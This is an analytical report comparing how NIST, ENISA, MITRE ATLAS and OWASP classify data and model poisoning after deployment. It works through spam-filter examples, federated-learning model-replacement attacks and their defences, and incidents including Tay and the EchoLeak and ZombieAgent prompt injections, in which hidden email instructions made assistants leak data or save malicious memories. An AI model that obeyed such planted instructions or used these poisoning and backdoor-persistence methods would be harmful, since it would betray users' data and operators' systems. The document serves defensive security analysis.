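NIST divides the life cycle into two stages and places all poisoning in one of them, but ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists ten stages and marks poisoning in eight, including two that cover live use. The EU agency's earlier report, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), describes the retraining of deployed models in more detail, but as routine maintenance, and does not mention that an attacker might exploit it.

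### Retraining as maintenance

The life cycle in the 2020 report has 12 phases. It starts with the business goal, goes through data collection, training and tuning to deployment and maintenance, and ends with an assessment of the model's value to the business. Retraining belongs to the maintenance phase, whose summary ends with "Retrain the model when needed." ENISA explains that the meaning of a model's inputs can change suddenly, for instance because of new regulations, or slowly, often because sensors deteriorate.

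ENISA describes several ways to update a model. The operator can regularly build a new one from a window of recent data. To save time and computing power, the operator can instead retrain only when needed, such as when predictions worsen or current inputs differ significantly from the training data.

The life cycle therefore loops back from operation to learning, but the description of maintenance doesn't mention sending the recent data through pre-processing, the phase that includes data cleaning. The list of assets defines training data as "the initial data that is used to develop a ML model". It assigns the model, its users and the monitoring tools to the maintenance phase, but none of its ten kinds of data. An analyst who used the list to decide what needs protection during maintenance would leave out newly collected emails or ratings.

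### Can an attacker choose when a model retrains?

Whether operators retrain on a regular schedule or when needed also affects security, although ENISA discusses this choice only in terms of cost. In the spam example, the attacker's main difficulty was waiting for the operator to retrain the filter. If changes in the data trigger retraining, an attacker may be able to cause it instead of waiting.

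Suppose a monitor learned from readings that average 20, and the operator retrains it whenever a week's average differs from that by more than 1. An attacker who supplies 10% of the readings can trigger a retraining by sending values slightly above 30, because

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 30 = 21.$$

The operator then retrains the monitor on a week of data that includes the attacker's readings. Screening might remove such extreme values, but only if the operator screens the data before both calculating the average and retraining.

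ENISA treats a large difference between old and new data as a possible sign of drift, which may call for retraining. But drift may itself be a sign of poisoning, according to MITRE, and if it is, retraining on the new data is the wrong response. An operator should therefore find out why the data changed before retraining the model on it.

With a four-week training window and weekly retraining, a planted message influences four versions of the model and then drops out of the training data. A longer window would dilute the message more but keep it for longer.

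### Poisoning threats and the assets they affect

The 2020 report describes 74 threats and lists the groups of assets that each one affects. Several of them are forms of poisoning or closely related to it:

| Threat | What happens | Affected assets |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone puts false data into the training or validation set | Processes, tools, models |
| Backdoor attacks on training datasets | Someone adds a trigger pattern to some of the examples | Data |
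| Label manipulation or weak labelling | Someone switches labels, or labels them carelessly | Processes, data |
| Overloading a labelled dataset | Someone adds random samples until no useful model can result | Data |
| Compromise of data providers | A supplier inserts, changes or deletes data | Actors |
| Model poisoning | Someone replaces the model file with a poisoned one | Models, actors |
| Reduced effectiveness of results | Users misunderstand the service, or "de-train" the model with altered inputs | Processes, actors |

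The last threat comes closest to poisoning through ordinary use. However, ENISA groups it with honest misunderstandings by users and does not list data among the affected assets. Oddly, the data-poisoning entry doesn't list data either. That entry does include attackers with "legitimate access" to the training set, which could describe a customer whose ratings the operator uses for training. Both entries are therefore worth checking when assessing a chatbot that learns from ratings.

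ENISA's report does not fully explore threats to sensors, and the agency assumes in a footnote to the life cycle that the data sources "have been protected and are considered to be secure". The industrial attacks that Kravchik and colleagues describe would violate that assumption because the attacker falsifies a sensor's readings.

The threat list includes one relevant weakness in how companies manage sensors. A company may give a group of sensors permission to update a dataset and later add that group to several larger groups. It then becomes hard to check which permissions each sensor has inherited, and an untrusted source may gain more access than the company intended.

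### Eight stages out of ten

The 2021 report defines poisoning as altering data or a model to change an algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction". This covers both data poisoning and model poisoning. ENISA treats label modification, in which the attacker corrupts the labels of training data, as a special case. A table shows the stages at which each threat is likely to occur:

| Stage | Poisoning | Label modification | Evasion |
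|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Yes | Yes | |
| Data cleaning | Yes | Yes | |
| Data preprocessing | Yes | Yes | |
| Model design | Yes | | |
| Model training | Yes | Yes | |
| Model testing | | | |
| Optimisation (tuning) | Yes | | |
| Model evaluation | | | |
| Model deployment | Yes | | |
| Monitoring | Yes | | Yes |

The marks under deployment and monitoring could mean that attackers can poison the data a model collects in use, or that they can tamper with the parameters of a live model, since the definition includes altering a model. ENISA does not say which it means. The marks for label modification stop at model training, which favours the second reading because corrupting labels requires influence over data. Yet a webmail user who labels spam as legitimate is corrupting a label while the filter is in use. To fit this into the table, an analyst has to count the user's correction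 as data collection for the filter's next version.

Poisoning is not marked under testing or evaluation, although the 2020 report counts false data in the validation set as poisoning. This omission fits the 2021 definition, because corrupted test data does not itself change how a model behaves. It can hide such a change, however, as in the earlier example of a spam filter tested on messages from its own archive.

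ENISA also places data creation outside the life cycle. This simplifies analyzing a dataset that already exists. In the spam attack, however, the attacker creates the data by writing the "watch" message, so the life cycle covers the attack only from when the operator collects the message.

The life-cycle stages in ENISA's 2021 report include monitoring but not maintenance, and ENISA does not discuss online learning or retraining on field data. Its closest remark is that training on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, "could be done continuously". Such training defends against evasion, and the defender chooses the examples.

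### Controls before and after release

ENISA links 13 of its 37 security controls to poisoning. Six are general measures, such as restricting access and training staff, and apply at every stage. The other seven deal more directly with data or the model's behaviour:

| Control | Stages |
|---|---|
| Control all data the model uses | All ten |
| Use reliable sources | Data collection; model design |
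| Remove suspicious training samples | Data cleaning; data preprocessing; model training |
| Enlarge the training set | Data collection; data preprocessing |
| Choose a more resilient model | Model design |
| Check the model for poisoning | Model evaluation |
| Monitor indicators of proper functioning | Monitoring |

Five of these seven controls have no mark under deployment or monitoring, even though poisoning does. One of the five, checking the model for poisoning, should have a mark there, because ENISA recommends doing it before release and "then on a regular basis". Someone who looked up only the controls for monitoring would miss it.

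ENISA's example of such a check is STRIP, which disturbs a model's inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. If an input contains a backdoor trigger, the prediction tends to stay the same whatever else changes. STRIP might therefore expose the classifier that misreads stop signs with a yellow sticker. It would help little with the spam filter, which has learned a lower score for "watch" and has no trigger to find. ENISA also warns that STRIP may be too slow for large datasets.

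Controlling all data is more useful for a system that keeps learning. ENISA recommends assessing how far to trust each source, checking the content for anomalies, and confirming that whoever issued a label is trustworthy. Vetting the people who issue labels is impractical for a public chatbot, as is following OWASP's advice to restrict the feedback loop to authorised staff.

ENISA suggests diluting the poison by enlarging the training set through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples. It notes that this works less well against backdoors. It may not work against other attacks either if the operator also copies the poisoned examples. In the spam example, 60 of the 1,050 legitimate messages contained "watch" after the attack. If the operator added two altered copies of each message and the copies kept that word, 180 of 3,150 would contain it. The proportion is the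 same, so the word's score would stay at about 0.41.

The indicators for monitoring include "peaks of change in model behavior". A sudden attack might produce a peak, but the slowly poisoned detector described earlier never moved by more than 2% of its radius in a week. To catch an attack like that, the operator would also need to measure change since a trusted version.

### Are several stages better than one?

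For a continually retrained system, listing poisoning under several life-cycle stages is safer than listing it only under training. ENISA's table also lists it under monitoring, which gives analysts a reason to ask how an attacker could change the model after release. They might never ask this if the table listed poisoning only under training.

But the marks don't show what happens at each stage. The spam attack involves at least four of the eight:

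1. The spammer's message arrives while the current filter is in use (monitoring), and the operator stores it for the next version (data collection).
2. On Sunday the operator retrains the filter (model training).
3. The new version goes live (model deployment).
4. The following week it lets the campaign through (monitoring again).

The table cannot show this order, or that monitoring comes up twice for different reasons. Its marks, like ATLAS's Persistence label, also don't distinguish this attack from tampering with a dataset before release.

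The table marks poisoning at so many stages that it also offers little help in deciding where to look first. Evasion has one mark, under monitoring, which places the attack in live use. For poisoning, the analyst has to work out which stages matter for a particular system.

A separate stage for retraining would solve part of the problem. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), which cites both ENISA reports, includes an "additional learning" phase, in which the operator retrains, validates, tunes and tests a model that is already part of a system. Sunday's refit would belong in this phase. The paper also distinguishes when poisoning happens (during data collection) from when it causes errors (during operation).

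Even so, Kawamoto and colleagues count additional learning as part of system development, so an analyst still has to remember that development can continue after release. They leave online learning to future work, and a separate retraining phase would suit it less well.

### Repeating the risk assessment

In its 2023 framework of good practices for AI, ENISA recommends "dynamic" risk assessments of threats such as data poisoning, and continuous risk management over the life cycle. This approach suits a continually changing model better than a single assessment before release would. However, the recommendation does not make retraining a trigger for a new assessment, so operators have to decide how often to reassess.

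Under the framework, operators should also consider their sector and how they use the system, such as for monitoring smart electricity meters. These details can matter more than the life-cycle stage. Suppose an electricity company looks for tampered meters with a detector like Kloft and Laskov's, which keeps learning from the readings it accepts. If one detector learns equally from 10,000 households, a dishonest customer supplies 0.01% of the data and can move the detector's centre by only about 0.0001 of its radius. If each household has its own detector, the customer supplies all the data and that limit disappears. The customer could eventually get almost any level of consumption accepted as normal by changing the readings slowly enough. Both systems would have the same marks in ENISA's table.

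## Is a malicious federated update a training attack or a deployment attack?

A malicious federated update is a training attack sent from a deployed device. NIST's training label fits because the update changes what a shared model learns, but the attacker's device and the devices that receive the resulting model are all in ordinary use. In the attacks described so far, the operator collected the data and did the training, whereas in federated learning it hands part of the training to its customers' devices.

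### One round of training

Suppose a company puts a spam filter on its customers' phones and does not want to collect their mail. It trains the filter in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the phones and sends them the current model, version 12.
2. Each of these phones trains its copy on the mail stored there.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which is the difference between its retrained copy and version 12. The mail stays on the phone.
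4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to version 12, which gives version 13.
5. The server sends version 13 to all the phones, including those that took no part in the round.

Version 12 keeps sorting incoming mail throughout, so a phone in step 2 is both a deployed product and part of the training system. A company that trains centrally can keep its customers away from the training server, but here the customers own the phones that carry out step 2, and a dishonest customer can change the software on their phone.

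An attacker who takes part in a training round also gets a copy of the model, because the server has to send it to every phone in the round. This fits NIST's description of a "gray-box" attacker, who may know a model and its parameters but not the training data. The attacker can therefore test an update on their own copy before sending it.

### How one phone can dominate the average

If $n$ phones take part and count equally, the new parameters are

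$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the update from phone $i$. Consider just one parameter, the weight that the filter gives to the word "watch" as a sign of spam. With invented figures, let the weight be 2.0 and let ten phones take part. Nine are honest, and their updates for this word cancel out. A spammer controls the tenth and wants the weight to be 0.

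An update of −2.0 would lower the weight only to 1.8, because the server divides it by ten. The spammer therefore sends −20, which makes the average −2.0 and the new weight 0. NIST calls this kind of attack model replacement or model boosting. The spammer does not need to know exactly what the other phones will send. If their updates totaled +1 instead of 0, the new weight would be 0.1, which is close enough.

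Many servers give more weight to phones that report more training examples, so the spammer can also cheat by overstating that number. Suppose each honest phone reports 100 messages and the spammer's phone falsely reports 9,100. The spammer's phone then has 91% of the total weight, so an unscaled update of −2.0 lowers the filter's weight for "watch" to 0.18.

### What clipping can and can't do

The usual remedy for oversized updates is clipping. The server sets a limit $C$ and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

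$$u_i' = u_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right).$$

With a limit of 0.5, the spammer's −20 becomes −0.5, and the weight drops only from 2.0 to 1.95. (The server also has to cap the number of examples a phone can claim. With 91% of the total weight, even the clipped update would lower the weight to about 1.55.)

A patient spammer could send the same update in every round, but the honest phones would pull the weight back. Suppose training on each honest phone moves the weight a fifth of the way back to 2.0. If $d$ is the distance from 2.0, then

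$$d_{\text{next}} = d - 0.9 \times 0.2\,d + 0.05 = 0.82d + 0.05.$$

This distance approaches 0.28 and never exceeds it, so the weight stays above 1.72. The weekly detector described earlier had a similar limit for the same reason.

A lower limit would give more protection, but it would also shrink honest updates. With $C = 0.05$, an honest update of size 0.1 would be cut in half, and the filter would adapt more slowly to new kinds of spam. NIST says that clipping and differential privacy, which adds random noise, usually reduce accuracy and do not fully prevent these attacks. Clipping also limits only the total size of an update, so the spammer can use the whole allowance on "watch", while an honest update is spread over thousands of words.

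The server could instead replace the average with a rule that extreme values hardly affect, such as the median. Suppose the nine honest updates are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the spammer's −20 makes the average −2.0, but the median is still 0. Most of the rules that NIST reviews instead try to identify malicious updates and leave them out. NIST warns that determined attackers can get past these defences by designing updates that satisfy the rule. The spammer could send −0.2, the same as the lowest honest update, and accept slower progress.

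These rules can also penalise honest customers. A watch dealer receives a lot of legitimate mail about watches, so the dealer's phone may send an unusually large negative update for the word "watch". To the server, this looks much like an attack. A filter that ignores such updates will keep sending the dealer's mail to the junk folder.

### How many phones does the attacker need?

How many clients an attacker must control depends on the attack's aim. NIST reports that attacks meant to make a shared model generally inaccurate have worked but usually require control of a large percentage of the clients, though it gives no figure. Targeted attacks can work by scaling up the malicious updates, so a single client may be enough if the server does not limit the size of updates.

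That phone still has to take part. If the attacker controls a share $p$ of all phones and the server picks $n$ at random, the chance that a round includes at least one of the attacker's is about

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a company with 100,000 phones that picks 100 per round, this gives:

| Phones the attacker controls | Share of all phones | Chance that a round includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
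| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |

Even ten compromised phones are a serious threat if updates aren't clipped, because the attacker needs only one successful round and can expect to take part in about one in a hundred. Clipping leaves those phones with very little effect, since they rarely take part, each clipped update counts for only a hundredth of the average, and honest phones have many rounds to undo the change. An operator deciding what share of compromised phones is tolerable therefore also has to consider the limit on update size.

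The calculation assumes that the server picks phones at random. If it favours phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, an attacker can keep a rack of phones plugged in and on Wi-Fi so that they are picked more often than they would be at random.

### False updates and poisoned data

The spammer may not need to control a phone. If they send customers the harmless "watch" message from the earlier example and the phones store it as legitimate mail, the phones then train correctly on misleading data and send genuine updates.

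Suppose training on an affected phone pulls the weight towards 1.0 instead of 2.0, again by a fifth of the distance. The phone's first update is −0.2, well under the clipping limit of 0.5. If five of the ten phones in each round are affected, the first averaged update is −0.1, twice what the single clipped attacker achieved. The weight then settles at 1.5. Every phone is honest, so a search for compromised phones would find nothing.

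| | False update | Poisoned data on an honest phone |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | What the phone sends to the server | Some of the mail the phone receives |
| Injection time | During a round, before step 4 | Any time before step 2, perhaps weeks earlier |
| Size of the update | As large as the server accepts | As large as normal training produces |
| After the attacker stops | Honest phones gradually correct the model | The effect continues while phones train on the messages |
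| NIST's category | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |

NIST assigns both the malicious federated update and the poisoned mail to the training stage, but that label fits the timing of the update better. The attacker sends the update during a training round, and the shared model learns from it soon afterwards. The poisoned mail, like Monday's message in the original spam example, arrives during ordinary use.

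Some attacks fall between the two. A phone's owner could fill it with misleading mail and let the company's own software compute the update. Checking that the software is genuine would not stop this, though it would stop someone from sending −20 directly.

The defences differ too. The server can't remove suspicious examples before training, because it never sees them. The phones could screen their own mail, which would help honest customers, but a dishonest one could turn the screening off. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack back to particular training examples. The server could at most trace the attack to a phone, and only if it kept the individual updates.

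The server may not even have access to the individual updates. In its discussion of privacy, NIST notes that cryptographic methods can protect training data and model parameters during training. If the company uses a method that lets the server compute only the sum of the updates, the server cannot identify the −20. The phones would have to clip their own updates, and the server would need a way to verify that they did.

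### How long does a backdoor last?

According to NIST, a shared model loses most backdoors unless the compromised clients regularly take part in training. A backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the parameters the model uses least.

The spam filter shows why. Suppose that the server does not clip updates, that the spammer has moved a weight by 2.0, and that the spammer then leaves. Honest phones whose mail contains the word move the weight a fifth of the way back in each round, while the others leave it alone. The table gives the distance that remains:

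| Rounds since the attacker left | All phones have the word in their mail | One phone in ten has it | No phone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.81 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.34 | 2.0 |

"Watch" is a common word, so training on honest users' mail would soon correct its weight. A made-up word that only the spammer uses would be a better trigger, because nobody else's mail would contain it. A neural network's parameters do not correspond as neatly to single words, but honest training still corrects only the parameters that it changes.

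An operator therefore can't assume that removing the compromised phones and continuing to train will repair the model. Going back to version 12 would remove a backdoor that first entered in version 13, but the operator has to know which round to go back to. Testing each new version between steps 4 and 5 can catch a general loss of accuracy before customers receive that version, but it probably won't catch a backdoor.

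### What does "model control" mean for one client?

NIST says model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks. It lists sending malicious local updates as a form of "model control", one of its six attacker capabilities. Its index has separate identifiers for model poisoning that harms availability (NISTAML.011) and integrity (NISTAML.026). The attack on the word "watch" would fall under integrity.

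"Model control" overstates what one client has, however. NIST defines model poisoning as an attack in which the adversary "controls the model and its parameters", but the spammer controls only one update out of ten and, after clipping, can move the weight by at most 0.05 in a round. For data poisoning, NIST requires control of only a *subset* of the training data. Referring to control of a subset of the updates would be more accurate and would prompt an analyst to ask how large that subset is.

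NIST's wording also makes the stage harder to identify, because it assigns model poisoning to the training stage but elsewhere describes it as an attempt to modify "the trained ML model". In federated learning both descriptions are correct, because version 12 is already trained and version 13 is still in training. NIST's stage axis also records the learning method, which helps here. An analyst can tell from "federated, training stage", but not from "training stage" alone, that the attack may come from a customer's device.

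### Federated learning as a security measure

ENISA's 2021 report mentions federated learning only as a defence and does not discuss clients that send false updates. One of its 37 controls is to use federated learning to reduce the risk of data breaches, since the data need not go to a third party. ENISA assigns this control to model design and model training and links it to the disclosure of sensitive data, not to poisoning.

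Federated learning makes some of ENISA's own measures against poisoning harder to apply. ENISA recommends checking the content of all data for anomalies, which the server cannot do if the mail stays on the phones. It also recommends giving each user as few access rights as possible, so that someone who submits inputs to a model, for example, cannot access its configuration. But a phone that trains the model has to hold its parameters. A company that adopts federated learning for privacy should therefore reassess the risk of poisoning, as well as the loss of performance that ENISA warns security controls often cause.

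OWASP's AI Exchange also lists federated learning among the controls that data scientists apply at development time, though it warns that the method gives poisoners more places to attack. A malicious update fits both its development-time and runtime groups, because a phone that sends one interferes with training and attacks a system in production at the same time. If the spammer edits the parameters on their own phone, the attack resembles what OWASP calls runtime model poisoning, except that it affects nobody else until the server averages the update with the others.

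The development-time label can also mislead an operator about where to put defences. OWASP's measures for this group include securing the development environment. In federated learning, that environment includes every participating phone, and the operator can't secure them all as it would its own servers.

### A foothold on the attacker's own phone

None of the 16 tactic definitions in MITRE's ATLAS mentions federated learning, but several fit parts of the attack. AI Model Access includes full knowledge of a model's internals, and the spammer gets much of that knowledge by taking part in the training. Testing an update on one's own phone is an example of AI Attack Staging, and MITRE warns that such offline work is hard to prevent.

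The persistence category fits an attacker who controls a participating phone better than it fits a spammer who only sends email. A phone that keeps taking part in training gives the attacker a foothold, which they may need to renew a backdoor as honest participants' updates weaken it. A backdoor in rarely used parameters can remain even after the attacker loses access to the phone.

Of the techniques discussed earlier, Poison AI Model fits the false update and Training Data Poisoning fits the misleading mail. The two are easier to distinguish here than in centralised training because the attacker supplies the parameter change in the false update, whereas an uncompromised phone computes it from the misleading mail.

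ATLAS has no obvious tactic for step 5, in which the server delivers the poisoned model to every customer. Lateral Movement comes closest, but MITRE defines it as gaining access to and control over other systems. The spammer never enters the server or another customer's phone, and the company's normal update process spreads the change.

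## Do the four sources classify the same attack the same way?

All four sources classify corrupting a live system's training data as poisoning, although they put it under different headings. They disagree more about attacks that plant text in a document store or an AI agent's memory. Planted text can keep affecting what a system does without changing the model's parameters.

NIST gives three real incidents as examples of poisoning after release, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. The evidence that these systems learned from what the attackers sent is weaker than NIST suggests in its short account. This affects the classification because NIST counts an attack as poisoning only if it interferes with training.

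### Did Tay learn, or only repeat?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that anyone could talk to through Twitter or two messaging apps. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay post anything by telling it to "repeat after me", and that others had tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements.

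Neither trick requires retraining, and a program that repeats a sentence on command may have learned nothing from it. Offensive messages that nobody asked for would be better evidence of learning, and MITRE reports in its ATLAS case study that Tay sent such messages to innocent users. According to MITRE, Tay used its conversations as training data, and attackers skewed that data with the repeat command.

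Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability" in Tay, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not say what the vulnerability was. Tay might have adjusted its parameters after each conversation, which would be online learning. It might instead have stored users' phrases and reused them later, which would be closer to planting text in an agent's memory. Strangers would have received unprompted abuse in both cases.

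Tay is therefore good evidence that the public can corrupt a released chatbot within hours, but poor evidence about how online learning fails.

### Attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter

Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers supplied false labels, so this is an attack on feedback-driven retraining.

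NIST's account of the attacks differs from Bursztein's. It dates them to about the same time as Tay, more than a year before Bursztein does, and says the attackers sent millions of emails. The two accounts could describe separate episodes, since Bursztein describes a regular problem. They could also describe two steps of one method, because a spammer needs spam in an inbox they control before they can report it as legitimate.

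Neither account shows that the attacks worked. Bursztein calls them attempts and reports no change in the filter's decisions. NIST writes that attackers tried to poison the filter, "enabling them to send other malicious emails without being detected", which could describe either their aim or the result. According to Bursztein, Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so corrupting one classifier might not have been enough to get a campaign through.

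It is also unclear how Google retrained the filter. Bursztein advises operators to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one and to launch it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of curated examples. This suggests that Google released new versions at intervals instead of updating the filter after every report, but the advice is general, and Bursztein does not describe Gmail's schedule.

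### The ransomware samples on VirusTotal

People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal so that security companies can examine them. In the incident MITRE describes, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several security vendors still classified them as ransomware.

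This shows that someone uploaded the files and that vendors labelled them. It is less clear whether any vendor then trained a model on them. MITRE says the variants "poisoned the dataset" used by the vendors' models, but it does not name a vendor, a model or an update, and the case study lists no references. Existing detectors may have flagged the files only because they resembled known ransomware. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, so the purpose is uncertain too.

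NIST cites ATLAS for this incident, so counting the two documents as independent sources would overestimate the evidence.

If vendors did train on the files, the person who uploaded the ransomware had to rely on them for the labels, whereas the spammers who attacked Gmail chose their own. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker does not control the labels, but it does not apply that category to the VirusTotal incident.

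### Planted emails and memories

Two demonstrations by security researchers in 2025 show how an attacker can change a system's behaviour without any retraining. Neither is evidence that criminals have done this.

In the first, called EchoLeak, researchers from Aim Security sent an email containing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to MITRE, Copilot retrieved the email as background for a later request, followed the instructions, and passed sensitive data to the attacker. The user did not have to open the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

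In the second, ZombieAgent, researchers from the security company Radware sent an email to a Gmail inbox that its owner had connected to ChatGPT. They hid instructions in the email as white-on-white or microscopic text. When the owner asked ChatGPT for ordinary help with the inbox, it read the email and followed the instructions. These also made ChatGPT save new memories with orders that, in future conversations, it should record sensitive information and carry out instructions from a particular email.

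In both attacks, injection time is when the email arrives and effect time is when the assistant acts on it. There is no learning time, because the parameters stay the same. In ZombieAgent, however, saving the memory has a role similar to learning. Deleting the email would end the attack before ChatGPT saves the memory, but afterwards the user also has to find and delete the memory.

### Is planted text a kind of poisoning?

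NIST classifies planted documents as indirect prompt injection, not as poisoning. The two need different repairs, which is one reason to keep them apart. In the spam example, deleting the planted messages left the score of "watch" unchanged until the next refit. Deleting a planted memory takes effect in the next conversation, without any retraining.

MITRE puts planted memories under Persistence, the same tactic as Training Data Poisoning. This makes sense from the victim's point of view, because in both cases the attacker leaves behind something that keeps working after they leave. Planted text can also be hard to remove. MITRE describes attackers who hide a false document inside an ordinary one, so that an operator cannot delete the false one directly.

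MITRE also does not require a change to a model's parameters to classify an attack as tampering with the model. Its technique Manipulate AI Model includes altering the template that assembles the text a model receives. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested such an attack on 18 models without changing their weights. The altered templates behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and then inserted the attacker's instructions.

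The two kinds of attack can also differ in how many people they affect. ChatGPT's memories belong to one user, so a planted memory normally affects only that person, whereas a poisoned model affects everyone who uses it. One exception is an assistant in a group chat, where one malicious message can affect the whole group.

MITRE groups the two attacks under one tactic but recommends different controls for them. Its Memory Hardening control involves recording the source of every memory update, keeping known-good versions, and undoing suspicious changes. MITRE assigns this control to three life-cycle phases, including "Deployment" and "Monitoring and Maintenance." It assigns its control for recording the source of training data to no phase after "Data Preparation." An operator who lets users influence both a chatbot's memory and its next training set will therefore find clearer advice about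 the memory.

Bursztein uses "data poisoning" even more broadly, applying it to a 2017 episode in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's position in app stores. If a store ranked apps by average rating, these ratings would lower the app's position even if no model were trained on them.

### The cases side by side

For each case, the table lists the category under each of the four sources, the stage or tactic that goes with it, and which of the three times that stage or tactic reflects. A placement is marked "Source" if the source itself classifies the incident or that type of attack, and "Inferred" if the placement follows from the source's definitions. The table uses the AI Exchange for OWASP and the 2021 report for ENISA.

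The rows for Tay and VirusTotal assume that the models did learn from the attackers' input. The rows for Gmail classify the attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

| Case | Taxonomy | Category | Stage or tactic | Time reflected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | AI 100-2 | Poisoning | Training stage | Learning | Source |
| Tay | ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | None | Source |
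| Tay | AI Exchange | Data poisoning | Development time | Learning | Inferred |
| Tay | ENISA | Poisoning | Eight of ten stages | All three | Inferred |
| Gmail | AI 100-2 | Poisoning | Training stage | Learning | Source |
| Gmail | ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | None | Inferred |
| Gmail | AI Exchange | Data poisoning | Development time | Learning | Inferred |
| Gmail | ENISA | Label modification | Three data stages and model training | Injection and learning | Inferred |
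| VirusTotal | AI 100-2 | Poisoning | Training stage | Learning | Source |
| VirusTotal | ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | None | Source |
| VirusTotal | AI Exchange | Data poisoning | Development time | Learning | Inferred |
| VirusTotal | ENISA | Poisoning | Eight of ten stages | All three | Inferred |
| Planted document | AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Inference time | Effect | Source |
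| Planted document | ATLAS | RAG Poisoning | Persistence | None | Category from source, tactic inferred |
| Planted document | AI Exchange | Augmentation data manipulation | Runtime | Injection and effect | Source |
| Planted document | ENISA | Poisoning, read broadly | Deployment and monitoring | Injection and effect | Inferred |
| Planted memory | AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Inference time | Effect | Inferred |
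| Planted memory | ATLAS | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | None | Source |
| Planted memory | AI Exchange | Augmentation data manipulation | Runtime | Injection and effect | Source |
| Planted memory | ENISA | Poisoning, read broadly | Deployment and monitoring | Injection and effect | Inferred |

(RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

The classifications of planted text under ENISA are the least certain. ENISA's definition of poisoning covers altering data to change an algorithm's behaviour, which could include planting a document, but none of its ten stages involves looking up documents.

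NIST's "training stage" and "inference time" labels refer to different events, and neither shows when the attacker acted. For the three incidents, "training stage" refers to when the model learns. For a planted document, "inference time" refers to when the model reads it, which may be months after the attacker planted it.

The Gmail attack fits a more specific category in OWASP's 2023 list than in the AI Exchange. Its false "not spam" reports match the list's Model Skewing entry. Bursztein also calls the attack "model skewing" and counts it as a form of data poisoning.

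### What the ATLAS case studies add

The table shows one technique per case, but MITRE breaks each case study into a sequence of steps. It gives Tay four:

1. The attackers reach Tay through Twitter (AI Model Access).
2. They exploit its use of conversations as training data (Initial Access).
3. They skew that data towards offensive language (Persistence).
4. Tay repeats the language to other users (Impact).

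MITRE's steps for the Tay attack place injection before effect, an order that the single label Persistence cannot show. MITRE does not list learning as a separate step. It mentions the skewed dataset in the third step and says in the fourth that Tay "began to learn" to produce offensive messages.

The steps also clarify two of the technique entries. MITRE classifies the second step as AI Supply Chain Compromise, so it accepts ordinary conversations as a route into training data, even though that entry doesn't describe them. It classifies the fourth as Erode AI Model Integrity, so that technique can cover damage done through training as well as individual inputs that fool a model.

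The VirusTotal sequence ends with Training Data Poisoning and has no Impact step, which is appropriate because there is no evidence of what happened after the vendors labelled the files.

### Published mappings

A mapping between taxonomies should let an analyst translate one label into another without losing information. The existing links do this only in part.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, takes its entry for the VirusTotal incident from ATLAS. It classifies the incident as "Ingest Poisoning" and assigns it to a life-cycle stage, "Data Preparation", which ATLAS does not do for attacks. But the classification omits Persistence and the order of the steps. Someone who saw only "Data Preparation" might picture a company assembling a dataset before release rather than a public service receiving files every day.

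When NIST takes the same incident from ATLAS, it also changes the label, from Persistence to the training stage, without mentioning the difference. The data-poisoning entry in OWASP's AI Exchange does not refer to Model Skewing, the closest match for the Gmail case, which makes that match harder to find.

MITRE links many of its techniques to ATT&CK, and its entry on costly queries cites OWASP's list for language models. But MITRE's entry for Training Data Poisoning has no references and no ATT&CK equivalent, so an analyst who starts there has to search for the matching NIST and OWASP entries.

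A one-to-one mapping would not work in any case. MITRE's single technique corresponds to five identifiers in NIST's index for predictive AI:

| NIST identifier | Attack |
|---|---|
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label poisoning |
| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning |
| NISTAML.021 | Clean-label backdoor |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning |

Matching AML.T0020 only to NISTAML.013 because their names are similar would hide the fact that the Gmail attackers chose their labels, while the person who uploaded files to VirusTotal did not.

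### Differences in wording and in substance

For Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, the sources differ mostly in wording. "Training stage" and "development time" both refer to the process that produces the next version of a model. Persistence describes how long the attacker's influence lasts, so an analyst can accept it alongside either term. ENISA's marks under live use can be reconciled with NIST's rule that poisoning occurs in training, because NIST also accepts that these attackers acted after release.

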